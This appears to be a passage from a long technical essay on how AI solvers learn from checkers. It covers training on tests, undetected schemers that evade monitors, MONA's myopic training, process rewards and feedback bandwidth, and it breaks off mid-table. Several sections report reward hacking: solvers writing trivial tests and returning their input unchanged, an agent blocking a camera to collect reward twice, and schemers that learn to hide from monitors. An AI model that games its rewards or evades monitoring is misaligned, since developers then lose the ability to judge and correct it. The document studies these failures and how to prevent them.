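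Frequent sampling may close the rest of the gap. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a method that learns only from accepted answers matched or outperformed more elaborate reward methods. A developer who filters a fixed batch once probably passes on little of the checker's judgment, at least on a task like Chaudhry's, but one who filters again after every update may pass on about as much as a reward would.

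Filtering can also lead directly to the checker's displacement. *CarePilot* (2026) describes a system that operates healthcare software. During training, one model proposes each action and a second, the critic, verifies and corrects it. The first model then learns only from successful sequences that the critic has approved. This step involves no reward, but the model still absorbs the critic's work. When the system goes into use, the developers drop the critic to save computation, on the grounds that the trained model now approximates the critic's reasoning.

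### Testing versions without training on the test

The last check in the worked example is a release gate on individual answers, which adds v to every request. A gate on whole versions of the solver adds far less, because the developer tests each version once. The case for gating versions rests on an argument that AI safety researchers have debated since 2025. The argument was originally about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the arithmetic applies to any quality that a test can miss.

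Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a solver, and one in ten would produce a good solver. A test passes 90% of good solvers and fails 90% of bad ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a solver without using the test, and then tests the solver. If it fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 solvers trained this way, 100 would be good, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 bad ones, 90 would also pass, so half of the solvers that pass would be good. The pass rate is 18%, so the developer should expect to need about 5.6 training runs (1/0.18) to get a solver that passes.

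Now suppose the developer penalizes the solver during training for failing the test. The argument assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to turn a bad solver that fails into a bad solver that passes. The penalty would push training toward such changes, so nearly every bad solver would pass. A pass would then leave the chance that the solver is good at about 10%.

The two procedures differ in more than how strongly they select, because in the first no solver changes in response to the test. The developer samples from the solvers that the training ideas would have produced anyway, and Bayes' rule applies to those. Actual practice falls between the two, because developers look at earlier scores when they decide what to try next, and each such choice leaks some information about the test.

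Discarding solvers that fail the test helps less when few ideas work or the test poorly separates good solvers from bad ones. If one idea in a hundred works and good solvers are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, discarding failures raises the chance of a good solver from 1% to 2%. Additional tests can help a lot if their errors are independent. With two independent tests of the original quality, a solver that passes both has a 90% chance of being good, though the developer now needs about 11 runs on average.

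### The case for training on the test

A published reply accepts the arithmetic but disputes the conclusion that it's always better to keep the test out of training. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(good, given a pass) = [P(pass, if good) / P(pass, if bad)] × odds(good).

Every term depends on how the developer trains the solver. In the original example, the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the initial odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are even. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, which makes the test useless, but it may also increase the share of good solvers. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by discarding failures, which gives 50%. If the ratio fell only to 3, a share of 25% would match the original result.

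Training on the test could have this effect if it happens early. A solver too weak to game the test may be able to pass only by having the quality being tested, and it might keep that quality as it gets stronger. Bad solvers that pass are close to bad solvers that fail, but this doesn't settle the question, because the rest of the training may already push solvers strongly towards one or the other.

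The original argument also depends on training runs being independent, but one team's ideas tend to share data, methods and mistaken assumptions. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of a team's ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but a team that keeps going until a solver passes ends up with a good one only 35% of the time, after about seven runs on average. In the half of cases where no idea works, the team continues until a bad solver passes. If the ideas either all work or all fail, the figure falls to 10% and the test achieves nothing. A team can partly avoid this problem by treating failures as evidence. In that extreme case, a solver that passes on the first run has a 50% chance of being good, but one that passes after a single failure has only a 10% chance.

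Discarded runs are also expensive. If the developer in the worked example needs 5.6 runs to get one past the gate, the break-even point rises from 926,000 requests to about 5.1 million. A developer who can afford only two runs has a one-in-three chance of getting a solver through, and will be under pressure to release a solver that failed. The reply suggests using a good test on small, disposable runs to find out which training methods work, instead of trying random ideas in full-sized runs.

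*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out how much training on a test would have to help. It concerns models that deceive their developers, and divides possible models into aligned ones, schemers that the monitor catches and schemers that evade it. Call their initial probabilities A, W and S. Training against the monitor removes the models it can catch, and those probabilities then have to go somewhere. If the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers stays the same, both become more likely. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies that ratio. The probability of an undetected schemer goes down only if

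R > 1 + W/A.

With figures close to those of the original example (A = 10%, W = 81% and S = 9%), R has to exceed 9.1. Restarting after each failure gives R = 1 if the runs are independent, as a commenter on the post pointed out. In the pessimistic outcome, training on the test leaves 10% of solvers good, and R = 0.1. The condition becomes harder to meet as the monitor catches more models, because more of them could become undetected schemers.

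Discarding failures doesn't meet this condition either. A developer who trains one solver and releases it only if it passes has a 9% chance of releasing a bad solver and an 82% chance of releasing nothing. If the developer instead keeps trying until a solver passes, the chance of releasing a bad one rises to 50%. Much of a gate's safety comes from the developer's willingness to stop after a failure, which the comparison between training and testing leaves out.

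The disagreement depends mainly on how much training on the test improves the solvers compared with how much it damages the test. This probably varies by kind of test. With an exact checker on ordinary tasks, rewards substantially raise the share of correct answers, as in Chaudhry's experiment, and refusing to train on them would be wasteful. With a test for deception, nobody has a good estimate of R. The post suggests building several seemingly unrelated monitors, training against some and evaluating with the others, but concedes that the result might not carry over to behaviour that none of them measures.

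### Holding back a second checker

A developer who has two checkers can train on one and keep the other for measurement. The developer then doesn't have to choose between a better solver and a trustworthy test, as long as the two checkers make different mistakes. The second checker can also show that a higher reward doesn't reflect greater ability, as in Zhang's experiment, or that the first checker is becoming less accurate.

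*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked such a decline in models that both create and judge images. A frozen judge scored the solver's images during training, as did an external panel that took no part in the training. The rank correlation between their scores fell as the solver changed. Over five rounds of 2,000 training steps, the researchers updated the judge between rounds using labels it had produced itself, then froze it again. Each update temporarily restored some agreement, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A developer watching only the judge's scores could not have seen this decline. Freezing a checker's weights prevents training from changing them but doesn't keep the checker accurate when the solver's output moves away from what the checker was built to judge.

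Solvers trained against a monitor can learn to hide what it detects, so a second monitor is most valuable where deception is the concern. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* objected that training against a monitor destroys a measuring device, that developers don't now have enough unrelated ones to replace it, and that institutions have an incentive to declare success once the visible signs are gone. Another participant replied that some failures are frequent and individually minor, so there is little point in watching them recur when training could remove them. Both positions are compatible with keeping at least one monitor out of training.

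Holding a checker back from training also requires controlling how its verdicts are used afterwards. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a solver writes programs from a few visible examples, a critic picks one, and held-out examples show whether the chosen program works more generally. The held-out examples are a fair test of the solver that wrote the programs, but they also filter its successor's training data, because the next solver learns only from programs confirmed to generalize. The procedure therefore uses fresh tasks in each round, so that no solver is measured on examples that filtered its own training data. If a developer reused the same held-out tests, they would soon become a second training suite, leaving no independent way to measure the solver.

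### Feedback without a reward

The remaining arrangement lets the solver see the checker's comments in training but never rewards it for the checker's approval. The most informative experiment on this is in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026). The solver writes a solution, the checker accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the solver revises rejected solutions, for up to 20 rounds when tested.

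Wu and Raghunathan first trained the checker. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution on its own often can when it is also given a correct solution. They therefore used a copy of the same model as a teacher, which was given the reference solution and wrote feedback, and trained the checker to produce similar feedback without the reference. They also rewarded the checker for correct verdicts. With an untrained eight-billion-parameter solver, the loop's final accuracy on hard mathematics problems was roughly twice as high with the trained checker as with an untrained one.

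Next they froze the checker and trained the solver inside the loop, a procedure they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The checker's verdict could end the loop or prompt a revision, but the reward depended only on whether the final solution matched the known answer. The solver had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. It could have earned high rewards by writing careless first drafts and relying on the checker to fix them, so its first attempts had no obvious reason to improve.

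Wu and Raghunathan tested the solver on about 150 problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, and on a similar number that it had solved less than 20% of the time. Without the checker, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the other. The same number of additional steps of ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement.

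A control experiment makes it less likely that the solver absorbed the checker's knowledge, which is the obvious interpretation even though no reward depended on the checker's verdicts. In this control, the solver wrote its own feedback in the loop, without a trained checker or reference solutions. Another control dropped the feedback and had the solver continue from the first half of a reference solution. The table gives average accuracy over the two sets of problems.

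| Training after ordinary reinforcement learning | First attempt | After 20 rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from half a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Loop with the solver checking itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Loop with the trained checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The solver that checked itself gained 6.1 points on its first attempts, compared with 7.5 points for the one with the trained checker. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore needed no outside checker. The remaining 1.4 points could be chance, because the test had only about 300 problems. Most of the gain seems to come from practice at revising solutions, and little from knowledge taken from the checker.

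Practice at revision may not be the full explanation either. Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a problem learns nothing when they all fail, as often happens on problems this hard. Revision turns some of those failures into successes, and so does starting from half a solution. Starting from half a solution involves no feedback and still gained 5.4 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reaching a correct answer by any means. Wu and Raghunathan ran one round of this training, on mathematics and with one size of solver, and did not test larger models or other subjects.

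These results give a developer reasons both to drop the checker and to keep it, because the solver absorbed some ability to do without one and also learned to make better use of one. After the solver was trained with the trained checker, its single unchecked attempts were right 31.2% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier solver's answers after 20 rounds of checking. A developer who wants to match the old accuracy with the least compute could therefore remove the loop. But the loop had also become more useful, adding 12.1 points to the new solver's accuracy compared with 6.7 for the earlier one.

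Other studies found less effect on first attempts, which the solver makes without feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on revised answers improved the second attempt but did little for the first. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained through conversations with a teacher that could see the solution. The model's first attempts improved about as much as with ordinary training, and only its later attempts improved more. Wu and Raghunathan started from a solver that ordinary training could no longer improve, and neither of these studies did, which may explain the difference.

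Developers who want a solver to absorb its checker can train for it directly. In one method that Song and colleagues propose, the solver writes an answer, reads a critique and writes a better answer. Training then makes the solver more likely to give the better answer to the original request without seeing the critique. Song and colleagues say this "compiles away" the need for feedback. If the critique is a test report, the solver may either learn a general rule or memorize the answer.

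Another method trains the solver to predict the checker's critique. Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict its teacher's comments, and it could then criticize and correct its own work without a teacher. It did better alone than with the teacher that could see the solutions. This comes close to copying a checker into a solver, and the solver learns by imitating the checker's comments, without using its verdicts as a reward.

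A solver can learn from a checker's comments even when they contain no verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers without giving the correct answer, a preference or a final judgment. The strong model then learns to answer without the comments the way a frozen copy of itself would answer after reading them. A developer who withholds verdicts but lets the comments into training therefore still allows the solver to absorb its checker, and comments can carry more information than verdicts.

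### Which developers would withhold verdicts

Keeping verdicts out of training has little effect on the cost of inference. Using the checker only to accept or reject versions of the solver, or holding back a test suite for measurement, adds nothing to the price of a request, so a developer who wants cheap inference has no particular reason to abandon either practice. Developers face more pressure to drop a check on every answer, for the same reasons as with any other last check. Checking every answer also leaves a record that someone can later train on, as a frozen solver's archive does.

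The main drawback of withholding the verdicts is losing the improvement they would have produced. In Chaudhry's experiment, a developer with no other source of training would have given up about 11 points of accuracy by not using the checker as a reward. Someone with only one good checker will therefore probably train on it. Withholding becomes attractive when there are enough tests to divide. A developer with a hundred tests could train on a few and hold back the rest, although tests by the same author may share the same gaps. Dividing the tests may reduce accuracy only slightly, since in Zhang's results training on far fewer tests barely affected accuracy on new tasks.

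Such a division is hard to maintain. When a new version fails the held-back suite, the quickest remedy is to add the failed cases to the training set, but the developer then needs new tests to replace them. A team that has to ship a product may reasonably decide that fixing known faults matters more than keeping the suite separate from training. Outside evaluators who keep their tests private can hold back verdicts more easily, because the developer can't train on results it never receives.

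Even under strict withholding, the solver can still learn the task from worked examples and public tests. As it does, it will pass the private suite more and more often. The private suite remains a fair test, but once it rejects almost nothing, the developer has to remember why its verdicts are better evidence than those of a suite the solver has trained against.

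## Short-horizon and step-level rewards

A developer who keeps training on the checker's verdicts can still limit which of the solver's actions each verdict reinforces. This matters when the solver works in several steps, because an early step can change how the checker judges a later one. Suppose the median solver first writes tests and then a function, and its score depends on how many of the tests the function passes. It can raise the score by writing a better function or by writing easier tests.

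Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide it into two kinds. Single-step hacking takes one undesired action, such as writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Multi-step hacking needs at least two actions that would not earn the high reward separately, such as writing trivial tests and then a trivial function. MONA is a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive for multi-step hacking even if nobody can recognise the hack.

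### From return to approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a solver to maximize its return, which adds the rewards for all later steps to the reward for the current one. In situation sᵢ, training favours the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for one step and E is the average over the ways the rest of the task might go. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. A step that earns nothing itself can still be worth taking if it makes a large reward possible later, and this is how reinforcement learning teaches planning.

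Myopic training sets γ to zero, so only the immediate reward r(sᵢ, a) counts. Suppose a set of valid tests earns 0.1, and the function written next earns the share of those tests it passes. It passes 70% of ten varied tests, but all of ten copies of a trivial test. With γ = 1, the return is 0.8 for the varied tests and 1.1 for the trivial ones, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under myopic training, both sets earn 0.1, so the solver gains nothing by writing easier tests.

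A purely myopic solver also has no incentive to do useful groundwork, such as reading a file before editing it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, therefore adds a second term and maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. An overseer who knows that a median function often fails on even-length lists can approve of a test for them before anyone has written the function.

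In a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as foresight through reward instead of optimization. The solver learns to prepare for the future only in ways that made sense to the overseer. The developer cuts each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary training algorithm on these episodes.

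### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about incentives, which uses a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. Training gives the solver an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the solver's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of action. Under ordinary training, each action affects every later situation and reward, and all those rewards count, so the solver has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

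The theorem describes what training rewards, which is not always what a trained solver does. A step that looks good to the overseer might also happen to set up a hack. Or a solver that has acquired its own goals might choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues take this second possibility seriously and offer no guarantee against it.

The solver still has an incentive to control the approval. If it can make a useless step look promising, MONA rewards it for doing so. The theorem rules out only the incentive to arrange future evaluations.

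### A solver that writes its own tests

In the experiment closest to the median example, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the solver on 649 short Python problems and evaluated it on another 500. For each problem, the solver first wrote ten tests, which a frozen language model scored for validity and correctness but not for coverage of the problem. The solver then wrote a function, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the function passed, minus a penalty for long code. The score for writing tests was weighted a tenth as much as this second reward.

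The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They trained ten copies with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both groups received the same rewards, and the only difference was that under ordinary training the reward for the function also reinforced the tests.

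After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of solver wrote better code, though the ordinary solver's tests were already narrower. By about step 500, the ordinary solver was hacking the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a function that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Later it repeated one test and returned a constant. The MONA solver called Python's sorting function. The ordinary solver earned more reward during training, but the MONA solver did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

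The solver sometimes wrote trivial tests during MONA training too, but it didn't adopt them because they brought no extra reward. The reward didn't favour thorough tests either, so the variety in the solver's tests probably carried over from the original model. Trivial tests are also easier to get right than subtle ones, so even a myopic solver has a slight incentive to write them. An overseer who also scored coverage would remove that incentive.

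MONA didn't stop single-step hacking. In some runs, the solver wrote functions that listed the expected tests and returned the stored answer for each. The penalty for long code eventually outweighed the reward gained this way, so the protection came from the reward rather than the short horizon.

### Blocking the camera

Two steps are few for a test of planning, but Camera Dropbox, a much simpler environment, allows up to 50. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

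Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already solved the task as intended. For each action, the overseer estimated how well this policy would do afterwards. They also varied the horizon (the number of steps over which training counts rewards) and added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer.

With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less reliable, so a longer horizon was needed to do the task well. Even with considerable noise, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but hacked less than those with very noisy approval.

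Farquhar and colleagues also started one version of the experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because a method that only kept agents from discovering the trick could not have corrected one that already used it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer's forecasts are hard to produce, but replacing them with observed outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model complete the task after each of the solver's actions and used the final reward as the approval for that action. The solver still trained on one step at a time, so it could not gain by coordinating with its own later steps, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model instead.

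The same would happen with the median solver. If a frozen copy writes the function and the approval is the share of tests the function passes, trivial tests again earn the highest approval. The solver never learns from its own second step, but the overseer's approval still makes the reward for the first step depend on the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help it finish the task itself. A less restrictive overseer judges how useful a step would be to the solver, without looking at what the solver does next. They expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market is riskier, because traders may foresee that a hack will succeed and raise their forecast without mentioning the hack. The overseer that depends most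 on outcomes plays out the whole task and reports the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The rule has some flexibility. In the comments on the blog post, one participant recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, so that it could catch simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link. Training the overseer on results is more dangerous because, as another participant pointed out, the overseer would learn to approve whatever raised the final reward and would stop limiting the solver.

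### Replacing the ideal overseer

Real developers don't have a policy that already behaves perfectly, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn the approval from data instead. Heath first confirmed the original contrast between MONA and ordinary training from result files the MONA team had released, without repeating the long training runs. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the first estimate minus the second as the approval.

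| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the best learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it also failed to do the task in most episodes. Heath attributes the failures mainly to insufficient training. The learned-overseer runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole can't block a camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about the overseer. A useful control would be to train an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking couldn't be credited to the short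 horizon.

The learned overseer also requires a classifier trained on examples of hacking, but MONA is supposed to work without such examples. A developer who has them could penalize the hacking directly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an overseer can give useful forecasts about a trick that nobody has thought of.

### Scoring each step

Much of the field instead uses step-level rewards to give the solver more detailed feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which give one number for a whole attempt, with process rewards, which score each step given the request and the steps before it. A model that produces these step scores is called a process reward model. If the median solver writes out its plan, a process reward could give a high score to sorting the list and a low score to taking the lower of the two middle values.

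A process reward changes how often the checker scores the solver, while myopic training limits how many earlier steps each score reinforces. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary and myopic solvers both received a reward for every step, and the ordinary solver still hacked its reward. If later rewards also reinforce earlier steps, the solver learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final score.

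Where the scores come from also matters. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that process rewards take more resources to obtain than automatic verdicts, whether people label each step or a computer estimates its value. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual estimate, in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so six successes out of eight give 0.75. MONA forbids such scores because they come from outcomes.

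Recent methods usually keep the outcome reward and add process rewards to it. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a checker for agents that examines intermediate results without sampling continuations or estimating whether the task will succeed. The checker's scores seem to satisfy MONA's rule, but training uses only the outcome reward for the first 50 updates and then combines it with those scores.

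Process rewards don't always improve a solver. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), training with one process reward model, itself trained on labelled steps, left the solver with lower average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than it had before training. Three other process reward models did worse than GRPO with outcome rewards alone, and only the paper's own method clearly did better. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports better results in a controlled setting where the correct steps were known. Adding a check of the steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 4% to 5% on problems harder than those in training, and reduced reward hacking. These results suggest that the quality of the scores matters more than their number.

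### Whether step scores teach checking

A solver that receives a score for every step might learn to check its steps. The most direct evidence comes from *PAPO* (2026), which compared a solver trained with process rewards to one trained with outcome rewards on competition problems that both answered correctly. The process-reward solver included an explicit check in 47.7% of its answers, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-reward solver. For example, after solving an equation and getting x = 9, the process-reward solver put 9 back into the equation, while the other stopped. Answers with a check tended to receive higher process scores, so training reinforced the habit.

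This shows that the solver checks more often, but not that it catches more errors. All the compared answers were correct, and a solver could learn to write checks because they raise its score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that combining process and outcome scores left fewer flawed steps in answers that were correct overall. A solver can achieve that by making fewer mistakes, without checking anything.

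Rewarding a model's judgments directly has a clearer effect. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) describes a model trained on 800 records of agents at work and rewarded for labelling each step correctly. On 200 other records, its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The model was trained as a checker, but a developer could use the same weights as a solver.

However, step-level rewards aren't necessary for any of this. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding only final answers. They tracked its score on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step is right. The score rose along with the model's problem-solving accuracy, and often sooner. On two of the four problem sets, it climbed sharply within the first 80 training steps. As with other base models, some of the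 early gain may come from learning to answer in the required format.

Feng and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. From their counts, DeepSeek R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on the others. For an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 73% and 31%. When strong models ranked their own solutions to very hard problems, they often accepted flawed ones, and precision fell below 10%. A solver that learns to check through ordinary training is therefore least reliable on the problems it finds hardest, where an outside checker would help most.

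Chen and colleagues trained three models only to solve problems. Just the largest, which also has seven billion parameters, clearly improved at judging, so the effect may depend on model size and on how much the model's solving improves.

An outcome reward can also train a checker to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it, label every step and then say whether the final answer was right. The reward depended only on that last judgment. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than that of any purpose-built process reward model they tested.

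They explain this with a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model could tell before reasoning, R. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, D. The next term is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's final error rate Pₑ, and the last is the uncertainty about D that would remain if all the step labels were known. If D is initially as uncertain as a coin toss (one bit), the model errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the step labels fully determine D (zero bits), the reasoning has to carry at least 0.53 bits about the step labels.

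The bound is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't require the model to find the wrong step. Knowing that an answer is wrong already reveals that some step is probably wrong. The experiments are better evidence that the model does find the wrong step, at least in mathematics. On agent tasks, where a bad step often does no lasting harm, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

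A developer who gives up process rewards therefore can't count on keeping step-by-step checking out of the solver. Some developers want the solver to check its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards from a learned checker to find and repair faults in its own proofs before submitting them. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), an agent assesses its progress in writing at every step, and training turns these assessments into rewards, so the agent supplies part of its own step-level feedback.

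### Influencing a checker and predicting it

The MONA results and the work on process rewards concern two things a solver can learn to do. It can learn to influence its checker, by writing tests that are easy to pass or by blocking a camera, and it can learn to predict which steps the checker will approve. Short horizons remove the reward for influencing later evaluations but keep the reward for predicting the current one. Under MONA, nearly all of the solver's foresight comes from this remaining reward.

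Suppose a solver writes a median function and the tests for it, and its overseer approves of tests for even-length lists but never thinks of the empty list. Training with MONA gives the solver no reason to write trivial tests so that its function will pass. It does give the solver a reason to include even-length lists every time, but none to include the empty list. After enough training, the solver will absorb the overseer's standard and propose the tests the overseer would have asked for, still omitting the empty list.

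A participant in the discussion of the blog post described how this process would end if a strong model proposed steps and a weaker, fixed model could question or change them. The strong model would learn to answer the weak model's questions in advance and to anticipate its preferences so well that the weak model never changed a step. The weak model might then look redundant, and a developer might remove it.

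This learning is desirable for MONA's purpose, which is to produce plans that the overseer understands. To propose such plans, a solver has to know what the overseer finds sensible. Shah, the paper's senior author, had predicted this kind of learning in the discussion with Garrabrant. MONA allows this learning and is designed to make the result safer, not to keep the checker's knowledge out of the solver.

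Scoring every step gives the solver more information to learn from. A task with 20 steps yields 20 scores instead of one, and the scores also show which steps the checker marked down. Step-level rewards therefore conflict with limits on the number of bits that reach the solver. When every attempt at writing a median function fails, pass-or-fail rewards give GRPO no learning signal, but step scores can still favour the attempts that sorted the list correctly. The process reward experiments on mathematics that produced mixed results used step scores when every attempt had failed.

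The evidence is stronger for the claim about influence than for the claim about prediction. The MONA experiments support the first claim well, since they measured hacking and performance on the intended task, but they didn't measure how accurately the solver could predict the overseer. The claim about prediction rests on the form of the objective and on indirect evidence such as the checking habit in *PAPO*. A developer could test it by asking the solver, before and after training, which of two steps the overseer would prefer, including in cases where the overseer is known to be wrong.

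### The price of short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a solver trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximize total reward. Their example of what a developer might lose is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but proved to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it in advance, so a solver trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

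How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well an optimal policy would do after each action, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If the approval reflects how well a particular expert would do, the solver will do at least as well as that expert. A solver can therefore surpass its overseer, but the overseer's foresight limits how far. MONA loses little when people can tell a good step from a bad one, but a lot when the solver could discover strategies that nobody would recognise as good.

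In the programming experiment, MONA's solver earned less reward than the other solver but wrote better code. A developer could see this only by using tests that the solver had not written. A developer who compared the solvers on training reward would have chosen the other one, which returned its input unchanged.

Competition makes this mistake more likely. Developers can lengthen the horizon a little at a time, and in Camera Dropbox moderate increases often improved performance. When the horizon became long enough for the agent to block the camera, the measured reward nearly doubled, from about 1 to about 2. A team that kept lengthening the horizon as long as the reward rose would pass the safe setting without warning.

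MONA adds no computation at inference, because the overseer is needed only in training. Its drawbacks are lower measured reward and more work for the overseer, who must make 20 judgments to approve every step of a 20-step task, instead of the one needed to check the outcome. The steps also have to be small enough to judge, which Farquhar and colleagues warn could become a severe restriction for very capable systems.

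They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. When a reader asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, one reply was that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and that ordinary training does better on the reward developers can see. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that the method reduces performance and that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval. It still predicts that myopic training will significantly reduce reward hacking.

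A developer would most likely accept the performance lost to a short horizon where a hidden failure would be very harmful and no trustworthy outcome check exists. Where tests are reliable, giving up that performance adds little protection. Developers have less reason to resist process rewards, because good ones can raise measured performance and can be added without giving up outcome rewards. Competition therefore pushes developers to keep the detailed scores, which give the solver more to absorb, and to drop the short horizon, even though the short horizon stops the solver from arranging its own evaluation.

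## Limiting how much feedback reaches the solver

A developer can cap the solver's feedback bandwidth, the number of bits about the checker's judgments that reach the solver. The cap has to cover every route, including rewards, test reports, and the scores developers use to choose a version of the solver.

Suppose the developer of the median solver now has a private suite of 10,000 small programming problems. The developer wants to use the suite to improve the solver and still trust the solver's score on it afterwards. Whether both are possible depends on how many bits of information about the suite reach the solver.

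### Bits per attempt

If a solver passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the solver passes half the time, 0.88 when it passes three times in ten, and only 0.08 when it passes 99 times in a hundred, because another pass is then no surprise.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why training can't extract more than this from a verdict, at least with GRPO and related algorithms. The checker affects each update only through the advantage, which is the answer's reward compared with the average for its group. If G is the update, R the unknown rule by which the checker gives rewards, and A the advantage, then

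I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A).

The left side is the information the update carries about the checker's rule, beyond what earlier training revealed. The right side is the uncertainty about the advantage before the checker's verdict. An advantage with few possible values carries only a few bits, even if the update changes billions of weights.

At no more than one bit of feedback per attempt, a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each receives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, made about 5.3 million attempts and received at most about 5.3 million bits.

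Richer feedback raises the ceiling. The table gives rough limits for one answer of 20 steps and 10,000 tokens.

| Feedback on one answer | Bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | At most 1 |
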